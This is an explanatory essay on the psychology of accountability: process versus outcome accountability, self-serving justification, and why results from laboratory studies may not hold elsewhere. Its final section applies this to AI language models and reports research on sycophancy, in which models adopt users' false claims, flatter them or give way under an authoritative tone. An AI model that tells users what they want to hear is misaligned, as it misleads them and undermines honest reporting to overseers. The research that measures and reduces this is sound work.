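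The forecasting tournament offers some evidence of how this can happen. Chang and colleagues measured diligence by behaviour that had accompanied accuracy in the previous three years. In all three groups of the experiment, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were still more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate.

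One possible explanation is that good forecasters include links and read the news because they want to get the answer right. Rewarding other people for the same behaviour can produce more links without the same care. The researchers tried to limit this by not telling participants exactly which behaviours counted and by having readers judge how useful each explanation was. An organisation that publishes its whole scoring formula would probably see more box-ticking than the researchers did.

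Outcomes can be manipulated too, as when teachers alter their pupils' test scores. People disagree about how to respond, partly because they trust different groups. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which American liberals favoured strict outcome accountability for corporate managers who had to provide equal opportunities, while conservatives favoured it for public school teachers. When participants learned that teachers had cheated in response to outcome accountability, liberals tended to blame the system and wanted to move to process accountability. Conservatives tended to blame the schools and wanted stricter outcome accountability. When the cheaters were managers, the two sides switched positions.

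### What a hybrid system gains

In the tournament, the hybrid group kept most of the advantages of both systems. Its averaged forecasts were nearly as accurate as the outcome group's, and individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate. The hybrid group's explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

A hybrid system, which scores both process and outcome, makes box-ticking less attractive, because a forecaster who adds three misleading cases to satisfy a reviewer may lose more in accuracy than she gains in her process score. It also gives people who find a better method a reason to write it down. Under pure outcome accountability, a forecaster who discovers that troop movements predict ceasefires better than official statements do might never tell anyone.

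There were reasons to expect the hybrid of process and outcome accountability to work less well than it did. Patil and colleagues noted that people who work for both individual and team rewards often concentrate on one and neglect the other, and that competing goals can delay decisions. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the hybrid system had overwhelmed their forecasters, but they tried only an equal split between process and accuracy, on questions that had clear answers within months.

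In many jobs, outcomes aren't known soon enough to evaluate people by them. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a war within 20 years may retire before anyone can score her forecast, so her supervisors must judge her mainly on her process. Chang and colleagues suggested that process accountability might also work best where people need to coordinate, or where standard practice reliably produces the desired result.

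A hybrid can also combine process and outcome accountability without taking a weighted average of them. Some investment firms limit how much risk their employees may take, which is a form of process accountability, and reward them for the returns they earn within those limits. A good return doesn't make up for breaking the limits. This arrangement suits work in which a bad method can cause serious harm before anyone sees the results.

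## Does giving reasons restrain self-serving moral judgment?

A forecaster usually has nothing to gain from a wrong forecast, but an official may have a personal interest in her own decision. Suppose a council official issues licences for market stalls. Applications closed on 1 March, but she can accept a late one in "exceptional circumstances", which the rules do not define. On 20 March a friend of hers applies and explains that his mother has been ill. Would she decide differently if she had to give someone her reasons?

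Having to give written reasons might restrain an official who is deciding whether to do a friend a favour, because she can't write "he is my friend" in the file. She has to find another reason, and if she finds only that his mother had a cold, she can expect a reader to ask why that was exceptional. The opposing argument is that she decides to help him straight away and only then looks for a respectable reason. If she can nearly always find one, having to justify herself improves the file without changing the decision. It may even do harm, since a favour is harder to challenge when it comes with a good explanation.

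These arguments are more compatible than they look. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a case that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer. If Kunda was right, the official may well decide before looking for reasons, but the duty to give reasons still stops her whenever she can't find a decent one. How much the duty restrains her then depends largely on how easily she can find one.

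### Grading one's own work

Students who grade their own essays have discretion over the grade and a stake in it. Before running their experiments, Sedikides and colleagues saw grounds for three predictions about how accountability would affect these grades. It might make no difference, because the reader had no power over the students. It might raise the grades, because people like to present themselves well. Or it might lower them, because students would anticipate objections or worry about seeming conceited.

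Accountability lowered the grades students gave their own essays in all four experiments. In the second, all 82 students knew that a named person would see their essay and grades. Half expected to defend their grades to this reader, and the other half were anonymous. The reader was either a distinguished doctoral student in logic and English composition or a high school pupil who hoped to go to college. Accountable students gave themselves an average of 7.71 on the eleven-step scale, and anonymous students 9.43. Students also graded themselves lower when the reader was the doctoral student (8.25, against 8.93 for the pupil), but the effect of accountability did not differ reliably between the two readers.

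Accountability had a suspiciously large effect in that experiment, about two standard deviations. The effect was less than half a standard deviation in the first and fourth experiments, which used much the same procedure. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

The fourth experiment, with 115 students, is the most useful for the official's case because it varied how critical the reader was. Some students learned that the reader was very judgmental, would go over every sentence and would keep notes. Others learned that the reader was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression. Accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.37 if they expected the harsh reader and 7.78 if they expected the relaxed one, which is almost the same as the average for all the unaccountable students (7.79). Expecting a harsh reader did not lower the grades of anonymous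 students (8.08). Students gave themselves lower grades only when they both had to defend those grades and expected a harsh reader.

Sedikides and colleagues think that expecting an evaluation makes people dwell on their weaknesses, which lowers the grades they give themselves. Students who expected the harsh reader reported thinking more about their faults as writers (4.47 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale). But they reported this after grading themselves, so giving a low grade may have made them think about their faults. The explanation also fits the results poorly. Grades fell sharply only when students were accountable to a harsh reader, but this combination had no special effect on how much they thought about their weaknesses.

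These students stood to gain only a flattering view of their own writing. The official could lose a friend, and an experiment with essays can't show whether expecting a harsh reader would outweigh that risk.

### Anger at the wrong person

People can also let a feeling affect a judgment when they know it shouldn't. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, showed participants a film clip that either made them angry or left them calm. The participants then judged, in what seemed to be a separate study, how responsible people in unrelated cases were for harm they had caused. Some participants were accountable and others were anonymous.

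Anger from the film made the anonymous participants more punitive towards people who had nothing to do with it. Accountability weakened this effect, although the accountable participants were no less angry. They seem to have relied less on their anger when judging and paid more attention to what the person in each case had meant to do.

This supports the idea that giving reasons restrains judgment, since "I have just seen an upsetting film" is no reason to punish a stranger. The participants had no stake in the verdicts, though. Someone who notices that she is angry about a film loses nothing by setting the anger aside, while an official who sets friendship aside has to give her friend bad news. Members of the same team later found that anger about a serious crime made people harsher towards others only if the criminal had gone unpunished. The anger may therefore have been partly a wish to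 see justice done, which people might be readier to defend to an audience than an ordinary bad mood.

### Other people's money

In *moral hazard*, a person who makes a decision gets much of the possible gain while others bear most of the risk. Suppose a fund manager can put a client's money into an investment that is equally likely to gain £20,000 or lose £30,000. The investment loses £5,000 on average, but if the manager receives a tenth of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss, she makes £1,000 on average.

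A financial adviser may earn a commission on an investment that loses money on average. If her client looks only at the result, she has little reason to hold back, because half the time she will have a profit to show and the rest of the time she can blame the market. If she must explain why she chose the investment, she needs a justification other than her commission.

Pitesa and Thau tested this in 2013, in three studies of investment decisions with other people's funds. Power made people more self-serving, but only without process accountability, which means having to answer for the reasons behind a decision and not just its outcome. *Perilous and Unaccountable*, by Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, reports that people in these studies made fewer self-interested decisions when they were held accountable in this way.

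In the forecasting tournament, outcome accountability produced better judgments than process accountability. The two findings are compatible because forecasters who answer for accuracy want the same thing as their supervisors, who can therefore let them choose their own methods. The fund manager's interests differ from her client's. Over a few hundred repetitions, a bet that loses £5,000 on average would show up as a loss, but a client who sees only three or four investments can't tell whether poor results come from her policy or from chance.

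Across 13 studies with 26,880 observations, Brady and colleagues found that people high in dominance, who gain rank by being forceful and intimidating rather than by earning respect for their skills, were the most likely to take risks at other people's expense. These people also preferred to be held accountable for outcomes rather than process. An organisation that lets its most forceful managers negotiate how it will judge them may therefore end up judging them by outcomes, which is the weaker check, even though they need the stronger one.

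Brady and colleagues point out that moral hazard differs from cheating because the decision-maker breaks no rule and has full authority to choose. The stall official is in a similar position, since nobody could show that she had misapplied "exceptional circumstances" when the phrase has no fixed meaning.

### When the standard can stretch

Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, studied how such vagueness affects people's judgments. He distinguished justifiable factors, which a person thinks she should consider, from unjustifiable ones, which she wants to consider but knows she shouldn't. In the official's case, the mother's illness is justifiable and the friendship is not. Hsee proposed that an unjustifiable factor would have more influence when the justifiable ones were ambiguous, or "elastic", and found this in two studies in different contexts.

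If only a hospital stay counted under the rules, the official would have to refuse her friend or openly break them. Because the word in the rules is "exceptional", she can tell herself that a mother's illness is more serious than it sounds. Hsee's results suggested that people do this to satisfy themselves. If so, the official has to convince herself before anyone else reads the file, and she judges her own reasons leniently.

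People can do the same thing when each fact is clear but nobody has settled how much it counts. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six studies on choices between applicants for jobs and college places. People whose choices were biased by gender or race inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. If the hiring manager from earlier wants a man, she can justify choosing Ben, who had the better test score, over Anna, who had more experience, by deciding that tests are the best guide to ability. If Ben had been the more experienced one, she could have decided that experience matters most.

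A panel that reads only one of these explanations has nothing to object to. The bias appears only when someone compares decisions and notices that the manager values experience when a man has more of it and test scores when a man has higher ones. Norton and colleagues could see it because they gave different participants different versions of the applications. A reviewer would have to read twenty of the manager's files together and check whether her standards stay the same.

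The manager may be sincere. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found that people's level of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. Their second study indicated that the justifications arose naturally as people evaluated the candidates, and were not only a strategy adopted afterwards. Asking a sincere manager to be honest about her reasons would achieve little, because she would report the reasons she believes she had.

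People find excuses easily, but that doesn't establish whether an audience makes them look harder for one. Hiring experiments have given mixed results on this question. In some, people who expected to justify their choices discriminated less.

A more reliable remedy may be to set the criteria in advance. In three studies reported in *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen had participants consider men and women for jobs associated with one sex. Participants changed their idea of what the job required to fit the credentials of the applicant whose sex they preferred, though they did not think the male and female applicants had different strengths. When participants had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

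Committing to a position usually makes people less self-critical, because they turn to defending it (defensive bolstering). Here commitment helped, because the participants committed to a standard without knowing whom it would favour. The council could do the same by having the official write down in January, before anyone is late, what counts as exceptional. This would work less well if she already knew that her friend's mother was ill and that he always files late.

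### Is moral reasoning mainly for persuading others?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has used Tetlock's research to argue that the official's behaviour is typical. He thinks people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and then reason to defend them, much as a press secretary defends whatever the president has already decided. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he wrote that accountability leads people to explore a question openly only under the conditions Lerner and Tetlock had listed, such as knowing early that they will be held accountable and not knowing the audience's views. Haidt thought that these conditions rarely occur together, and that the rest of the time people reason to support what they already think or to look right to others.

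The experiments on bolstering and conformity support part of this. But Haidt also claims that the favourable conditions are rare in everyday life, and laboratory experiments cannot show how often a real official faces an informed stranger. The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues also does not fully fit the press secretary picture, because participants' private thoughts shifted towards the audience's views along with their stated opinions.

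The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber start from much the same observations but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their *argumentative theory of reasoning*, set out in 2011, holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to exchange arguments. Someone who wants to persuade others should look for points that support her own side, and she need not refine them until somebody objects. Her listeners want to avoid being misled, so they should be more demanding. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and rather lazy when they produce reasons, but better at judging the reasons of others.

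Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer. The participants could evidently recognise a bad argument, but had not examined theirs closely while they thought of it as their own.

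Haidt largely accepts this point, since he too thinks that individuals reason poorly alone and that groups can do better if their members disagree and still trust one another. Researchers still dispute how much a listener can improve moral reasoning. Trouche and colleagues used problems whose correct answers people can recognise once somebody explains them, whereas a question like "Was this illness exceptional?" has no such answer. Listeners are also less demanding when they already like the conclusion, and they can't question facts they haven't been told, such as the friendship between the official and the applicant.

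If Mercier and Sperber are right, the usual accountability experiment leaves out the most useful stage, in which a live audience could reject a weak reason and ask for a better one. Sedikides and colleagues recorded the students' grades before any conversation about them, so they measured only the effect of expecting to be questioned. An official who expects to file a form that nobody answers gets only the benefit of anticipating an audience.

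### The official and her friend

When the official knows her audience's views, the social contingency model predicts that she will conform to them. If her supervisor believes in enforcing deadlines strictly, she refuses her friend. If he likes to give small traders a chance, she grants the exception and mentions small traders in the file. In neither case does she ask herself whether the illness was exceptional. Tetlock and colleagues tested this prediction with students' opinions on public policy, where the students had no friend to protect. A strict supervisor might influence the official less than a conservative stranger influenced those students, because agreeing with him would mean refusing her friend.

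If an independent reviewer whose views she doesn't know will read the file, she should look for objections before she decides. The obvious objection is that last year she turned down a stranger with a similar story. She might then refuse, or she might add a paragraph on why this case is different. The model predicts more clearly that she will consider both sides than which way she will decide. The essay experiments come closest to testing this. The students did not know what the reader thought of their work, and they judged themselves more strictly. Their grades show restraint when a little pride was at stake, but the experiments didn't test what people do when they could put the same effort into a better excuse.

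The reviewer might instead be sympathetic because he also knows the friend and thinks him a decent man. The official again knows her audience's views, but this time the easiest position to defend is the one she already wanted to take, so conformity and self-interest both favour it. The closest evidence comes from the fourth essay experiment, in which a relaxed reader did not make students any stricter with themselves. But that reader was merely undemanding. A reviewer who actively wants the friend to have his licence might make the official more willing to favour him than she would have been alone.

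Sedikides and colleagues suggested that accountability could fail to curb inflated self-assessments when one member of the audience is favourable and another is not, because people can count on partial backing for an inflated claim. They thought it might still work if the critic had the higher status. They also expected that people who learn only after grading themselves that they must defend the grade would bolster it defensively. They left all three ideas to future research.

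The official could also already be committed, if she told her friend over dinner that the licence would be no trouble. She might then give even a strict supervisor a longer defence of the exception instead of refusing the licence. This follows from the results on commitment, but those came from students defending political opinions and administrators defending failing policies. None of the experiments described here asked people to justify a favour they had already promised a friend.

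## Do the findings hold outside the laboratory?

Most of the experiments described so far used students, who worked on an invented problem for one session and expected to explain themselves to a stranger. The council official with the late application has a supervisor she has known for years, dozens of other cases and a job she could lose. To predict her behaviour from the students', we need to know how reliable the experimental results are and how much her situation differs from theirs.

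### What five decades of experiments measured

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They examined whether accountability changed decisions, behaviour and outcomes, and whether features such as its timing mattered. They found many desirable effects on individuals' decisions and behaviour, but warned that the findings do not always carry over to public administration.

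In the supplement to their review, Aleksovska and colleagues explain that they scored each test of an effect as 1 if the effect was positive, −1 if it was negative and 0 if there was none, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result, for example, average 0.67. This method gives an experiment with 40 people as much weight as one with 1,000, and a tiny improvement as much weight as a large one. The averages therefore measure how consistently researchers found an effect, but not whether it would make much difference in an office.

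The review also covers a wide range of experiments. Its supplement lists, among others, field experiments on monitoring corruption in Indonesia and on police body cameras in Mesa, Arizona, although wearing a camera doesn't by itself require an officer to give reasons for his actions.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a Dutch study that draws on the review, reports that 83 per cent of this research took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used students. Researchers most often found that accountable people took longer to decide. The extra time could mean more careful thought, but people can also spend it composing a defence. Only 26 tests concerned decision quality, which an organisation would care about more.

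Accountability had consistently larger effects on students than on professionals. Students tend to be more compliant, so they may take an experimenter's request for reasons more seriously. Professionals who are used to reviews, like the auditors, may also have less room to improve. But a stranger who records participants' reasons has no power to fire them, as a boss might. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals respond to a mild request for reasons, while understating the effect of a powerful boss.

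### Small groups and few replications

Many of the classic experiments were small. Tetlock's 1983 experiment with the murder file had 72 participants, which leaves at most 12 for each combination of notice and order of evidence. A difference between two groups of 12 must reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, researchers will miss it about four times in five, and when they do find it, they will overestimate its size. They can reduce the problem by combining groups, as Tetlock and Boettger did in their dilution experiment.

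Small samples matter less when other laboratories repeat the work, but this has rarely happened. Sluga's dissertation *Hour of Judgment* (Erasmus University Rotterdam) notes an "almost complete lack of independent replication studies" on process and outcome accountability.

Some of the existing replications have failed. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, reported that accountability made people less loss averse, and attributed this to greater mental effort. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, tested whether process or outcome accountability caused this. Neither had any effect in their first two experiments, so in the third they followed Vieider's materials and procedure closely, recruited almost twice as many people, and again found no effect. A Bayesian test, which compares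 how well rival hypotheses predict the data, gave substantial support to the hypothesis that accountability made no difference.

Schulz-Hardt also worked on the failed replication of Simonson and Staw, so much of the discouraging evidence comes from one group of researchers. A different team's 2020 replication of a study on regret, accountability and the attraction effect, listed by FORRT, had mixed results. In large replication projects across the social and behavioural sciences, roughly half of the findings have replicated, so a few failures do not discredit hundreds of experiments. But both clear failures concern the claim that accountability reduces a well-known bias, and reducing bias is the main reason organisations might want accountability.

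Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, would also help. Dhanda and colleagues preregistered their replication of Staw's investment study, but it tested personal responsibility without an audience. No large preregistered replication of the 1989 experiment on policy opinions seems to exist. Two student theses failed to reproduce that experiment's most useful finding, that people with an unknown audience think in more complex ways.

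### Judges, regulators and a bankruptcy

The Dutch study adapted Tetlock's murder case for people who judge evidence for a living. Participants read 18 pieces of information about a semi-public organisation that had gone bankrupt. Half of the pieces suggested that its chief executive was guilty of mismanagement, and half that he wasn't. Participants had limited time and could not take notes or look back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating from memory.

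The researchers began with 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals. Accountability made no difference, apparently because some participants missed or ignored the notice that someone would assess their judgments.

The researchers then tested 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to the peers and professors in their workshop. This accountable group remembered more of the evidence correctly (p = .008) and made fewer errors (p = .027). Their reasoning was no more integrated, and they were about as likely as the others to list unconnected points.

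This is some of the better evidence that early notice of accountability helps professionals. It also fits the earlier research, in which early notice improved people's memory of the murder file more reliably than the complexity of their thinking. It is hard to say why the experiment worked with the judges but not the regulators, because the researchers changed both the participants and the form of accountability. If the form made the difference, a line in the instructions saying that somebody may review the file probably has little effect, because it is easier to ignore than having to face one's colleagues the same afternoon.

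Professional experience did not prevent bias. In the first two samples, people judged the chief executive more harshly if they had read the incriminating evidence last, and this recency effect was slightly stronger among the regulators than among the students. The regulators recalled the evidence much more accurately, though, perhaps because they were more familiar with this kind of case. Almost half made no mistakes, compared with 8 per cent of the students.

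The setting was still artificial, because professors in a training workshop have little power over a judge's career and nobody's livelihood depended on the verdict.

### Advertising staff and their own supervisors

An experimenter can tell students who their audience is, but employees already have people to answer to at work. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown's 1999 experiment with advertising staff, participants first judged 12 advertisements privately. They then saw research data on the advertisements and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

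Accountable staff in research and account service gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less weight than theirs did. Supervisors in research and account service are likely to favour quantitative analysis, and those in creative departments empathy and personal judgment. Having to give reasons seems to have pushed staff in each department further towards what their own supervisors favoured.

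The paper calls this "policy bolstering", but it resembles conformity more than defensive bolstering, because the staff adopted a method they knew their audience approved of. Some may also have been defending their initial private judgments, but that would not easily explain why the departments moved in opposite directions.

Accountable staff paid close attention to the research. When the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like, they relied more on their own judgment. But accountability made them more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate. In Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment, by contrast, early accountability brought confidence closer to accuracy.

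Accountability can make it harder for a mixed group to agree. If an agency asks its analysts and designers to justify their views of an advertisement, the two groups may disagree more, and be more confident in their views, than if the agency had asked for a quick opinion.

### Restraint that does not last

A one-session experiment can't show what people do when a similar decision comes up next year. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021), a University of Notre Dame news article, summarises research by Brittany Solomon, Cindy Muir and Matthew Hall on sequences of decisions. The researchers examined chief executives of large American companies, Supreme Court justices who later faced a similar case, managers' memories of real decisions, and hypothetical scenarios. For the executives and justices, they studied political ideology as the bias.

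People who had suppressed a bias under high accountability tended to act on it when accountability fell. They thought about what would have happened if they had followed their own preferences, and regretted not doing so. A manager might pass over a friend while her boss is watching closely, then favour him later when her boss is paying less attention.

A manager who had already favoured her friend tended to keep favouring him even when she later became highly accountable. An exploratory analysis suggested that pride might be the reason, since people often thought the biased decision was the right one.

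Both results have parallels in the laboratory. The reversals look like Tetlock's "elastic-band shifts". Favouritism persisted, as one would expect if people had committed themselves before anyone asked for their reasons.

Researchers cannot randomly assign Supreme Court justices to be accountable, and a justice who changes position between two cases may do so because the cases differ. Researchers have more control over hypothetical scenarios, but people who imagine favouring a friend may not behave the same way with a real friend. The results are more persuasive together than separately because the methods have different weaknesses.

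Organisations often relax their supervision of people who have shown that they can be fair, partly because close supervision is expensive. Solomon and her colleagues wrote that this may be a mistake if those people were fair because they were supervised. They suggested keeping accountability constant, or persuading employees to share the organisation's values so that they need less supervision.

### Can an audience's views stay unknown?

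An experimenter can keep an audience's views unknown by not mentioning them, but staff in an organisation learn what their superiors want by seeing which reports come back with corrections and who gets promoted.

Some audiences can't hide their preferences. Sluga gives the example of a manager who rates her own staff. She knows without being told that they want high ratings, and she has to face them afterwards, so she tends to rate them too generously. Sluga suggests adding an audience that wants something else, such as a committee that compares ratings across managers.

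A familiar audience can still be unpredictable on a particular question. The hiring manager may know that the panel prefers insiders but not how it would choose between two of them. An organisation could also pick the reviewer at random after the decision, so that the manager knows someone will read her reasons but not who. This would work only if the possible reviewers disagreed with one another, because if all of them preferred insiders, she could conform to that preference without knowing who would review her.

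The uncertainty is also likely to wear off. A manager who has been through twenty reviews knows roughly what reviewers object to and can prepare for those objections without thinking much about the case itself. Experiments that last one session can't show how quickly this happens.

### Answering to several audiences

Public officials often have to satisfy several audiences at once. Regulators, for example, answer to politicians, courts, their profession and the public. They are also supposed to be independent, which makes it harder to decide who may demand an explanation in an individual case. According to Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, such officials have "multiple legitimate masters" and must often give priority to one.

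Suppose a minister wants a regulator to approve new medicines quickly, while the courts expect it to answer every objection. An official who does what the minister wants may lose in court. Conflicting audiences could therefore have much the same effect as an unknown audience, because in both cases the official has no obviously acceptable position.

Aleksovska and colleagues reviewed an experiment by Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) on this kind of cross-pressure. The paper's subtitle names two responses, "low-effort evasive tactics" and "high-effort quests for complex compromises". The official might evade the conflict by asking for another report, writing something too vague to offend anyone, or sending the file to a different department. Or she might work out a compromise, such as quick approval for patients who have no other treatment and a longer review for everyone else.

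The model assumes that people avoid mental effort, which gives some reason to expect evasion whenever it is easy. An organisation might get more compromises by setting a deadline and limiting referrals, although a tight deadline would also leave less time to find a compromise. If one audience is much more powerful than the other, the official may conform to the stronger side instead of evading or compromising. The advertising staff may have done something similar when they followed the habits of their own departments.

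### The case of intelligence analysts

In 2011, Tetlock and Mellers considered how American intelligence agencies should hold their analysts accountable. Analysts write for politicians whose opinions are often well known. Analysts who depend entirely on those politicians' approval may become sycophants who are afraid to report bad news, while those with as much job security as tenured professors may ignore what policy makers need and write only for one another. Tetlock and Mellers argued that the best level of independence depends on whether one is more worried about pushy politicians or about analysts with an agenda of their own.

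The agencies could choose more freely how to judge analysts internally. Standards issued in 2007 dealt mostly with process. Analysts had to describe the reliability of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The standards also included accuracy, but with the caveat that it can be hard to establish.

Tetlock and Mellers listed several reasons why it is hard to score analysts' forecasts. If an analyst warns of an attack and the government prevents it, her forecast looks wrong. A bad forecast can also make itself come true. For instance, troops who treat a neutral population as Taliban supporters can drive it to support the Taliban. It is also unclear how to score someone who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so she was wrong about the timing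 but still closer than most experts.

People also manipulate outcome measures. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Analysts could raise their accuracy scores by answering more easy questions or by persuading their superiors to count a miss as "almost right".

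Tetlock and Mellers nevertheless saw an important use for accuracy scores in protecting dissenters. An analyst who disagrees with her superiors may get a reputation for poor method, particularly if they are the ones who judge it. A record of accurate forecasts would give her evidence against that reputation. Analysts who knew this would have less reason to conform, provided the agency actually rewarded people who turned out to be right.

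They wanted agencies to test new forms of accountability in controlled field trials, introduced in phases, before relying on them, and did not recommend a particular system. The later forecasting tournament could not test the danger of sycophancy, because its participants had no politician to please.

### What accountability costs

If accountable people take longer over each decision, they make fewer decisions in the same time. An inspector who spends two hours on a case can finish 20 cases in a 40-hour week. If the prospect of a review adds half an hour to each case, she finishes 16. The other four have to wait, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the extra half-hour improves her decisions on the 16.

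Some people respond to accountability by not deciding, as in the drug approval experiment. Passing a case on is sensible when a colleague knows more about it. But if every official sends hard cases upwards to avoid blame, senior staff have to decide them all, usually with less time to read each file.

The evidence on stress is limited. Students who were held accountable felt nervous before a single conversation, but this is weak evidence about the stress of years of inspections. Sluga knew of only one experiment that had measured stress under both outcome and process accountability. It found similar levels, which does not support the idea that outcome accountability is more stressful.

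Accountability may also make people worse at tasks that require a new idea. Sluga describes research by Eskenazi in which process accountability reduced performance on remote associates problems compared with no accountability. In these problems a person looks for one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Thinking harder does not always help, because it can keep people working on an approach that will not work. A research department that asks its staff to justify every step might therefore lose good ideas as well as bad ones.

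Finally, reviews take up money and staff time. In *Calibrating Accountability*, Schillemans observed that governments had put more and more resources into holding public organisations accountable without a noticeable increase in performance. The resources were not necessarily wasted, because performance might have been worse without them. A public body could test a new review procedure by introducing it in half of its offices first, then comparing the quality of decisions and the size of backlogs in the two halves.

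## Does an AI system's reasoning depend on its audience?

Developers often want an AI system to explain its choices to an overseer, a person or another system that reviews the choices and may correct them. Most of these systems are language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The model responds to a prompt containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest question.

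An overseer is an audience, so the research on people suggests three effects to look for. A model might adopt the overseer's opinion, defend an answer it has already given, or consider more objections when the prompt reveals nothing about the overseer's views. Researchers have studied the first two closely, though rarely with Tetlock's theory in mind, but have studied the third very little.

### Agreeing with the user

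Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the views its user has expressed, at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes that she thinks the Danube is longer than the Volga and asks which is longer. The model is being sycophantic if it tells her the Danube when it normally gives the right answer, the Volga. Outwardly, this behavior looks just like conformity to an audience whose views are known.

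*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces how researchers have measured sycophancy. In early work, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then checked whether five AI assistants matched users' views, gave in to their factual claims or copied their mistakes. Newer tests cover other forms of sycophancy, with SYCON Bench measuring how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing and ELEPHANT measuring how much it flatters the user's self-image.

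Training on human approval could make a model sycophantic even if the model has no concern for its reputation. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, often train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), both people and rating models give higher scores to answers that affirm the user. If agreeing with the user earns even slightly higher scores over many thousands of ratings, training will make the model agree more often, including when the user is wrong.

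The hiring manager agrees with her panel because she expects to face it. A model trained in this way can agree with its audience without that expectation, because ratings given before the conversation shaped its behaviour.

### Is the user a source or an audience?

A user who states an opinion is both the source of a claim, which the model may treat as evidence, and the person who will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues tried to separate these two roles in four models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

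The experiment used multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained only the question. The researchers then added a claim in favour of a wrong option and counted how often the models switched to it. To make the claim plausible, they had another model pick the most tempting wrong answer.

In one version of the prompt, the models were told that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they were told that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions included the statement that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both. In a separate check, the models could use information about who would see an answer when it was relevant, so they probably had not just ignored it here.

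The source of the claim mattered much more. Models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it presented the claim as the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to switch to the source's answer, whereas answers aimed mainly at pleasing the user would have matched the user's.

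Shapira and colleagues concluded that sycophancy about facts is largely a failure of what they call in-context updating, the useful ability to revise an answer when a prompt contains good new information. Models do this too readily when a user makes an unsupported claim. But they also followed a user's unsupported claims more often than a neutral third party's, so the user did have some special influence.

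The models received a direct claim about a fact, and hiding their answer from the person who made the claim hardly changed their response. In the 1989 experiment on policy opinions, by contrast, people shifted towards the views of a partner who had made no claim to them, and part of that shift seems to have been only in what they said.

The notice that only correctness counted may have suppressed a tendency to seek approval that appears in ordinary conversations. A habit of agreeing could also persist when the user can't see the answer, just as a person may stay polite about her boss after he leaves the room. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that approval helped create the habit. It also used questions with right answers, and models may treat their users differently on questions of opinion.

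### When less agreement means more stubbornness

A model could avoid sycophancy simply by never changing its answers. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly and suggested the correct answer to them. These made up half of the questions in the comparison below.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
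|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from credible sources. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these percentages are not error rates. A model that accepted all the correct suggestions and no false ones would score 50 per cent in both columns.

Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar drawback. Models followed the user less often, but they also followed a reliable source less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (.87 for the four 2026 models). In openly available models, the researchers also set to zero a tiny set of weights (numbers learned in training) that supported sycophancy. This greatly reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but it made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and responsiveness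 to reliable sources therefore seem to share some mechanisms.

### Tone and pressure

A prompt can also push a model towards an answer without offering any evidence. *RAudit* (2026) compared polite and authoritative versions of the same criticism of a model's answer. The authoritative tone produced 49 additional changes from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, a net loss of 15 correct answers. The effect was strongest in weaker models, while GPT-4o responded similarly to both tones.

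If most of a model's original answers are right, even random changes will spoil more answers than they correct, so the imbalance alone does not show that an authoritative tone makes the model less discerning. But the criticism had the same content in both versions, so the additional changes must have come from the tone (or from chance).

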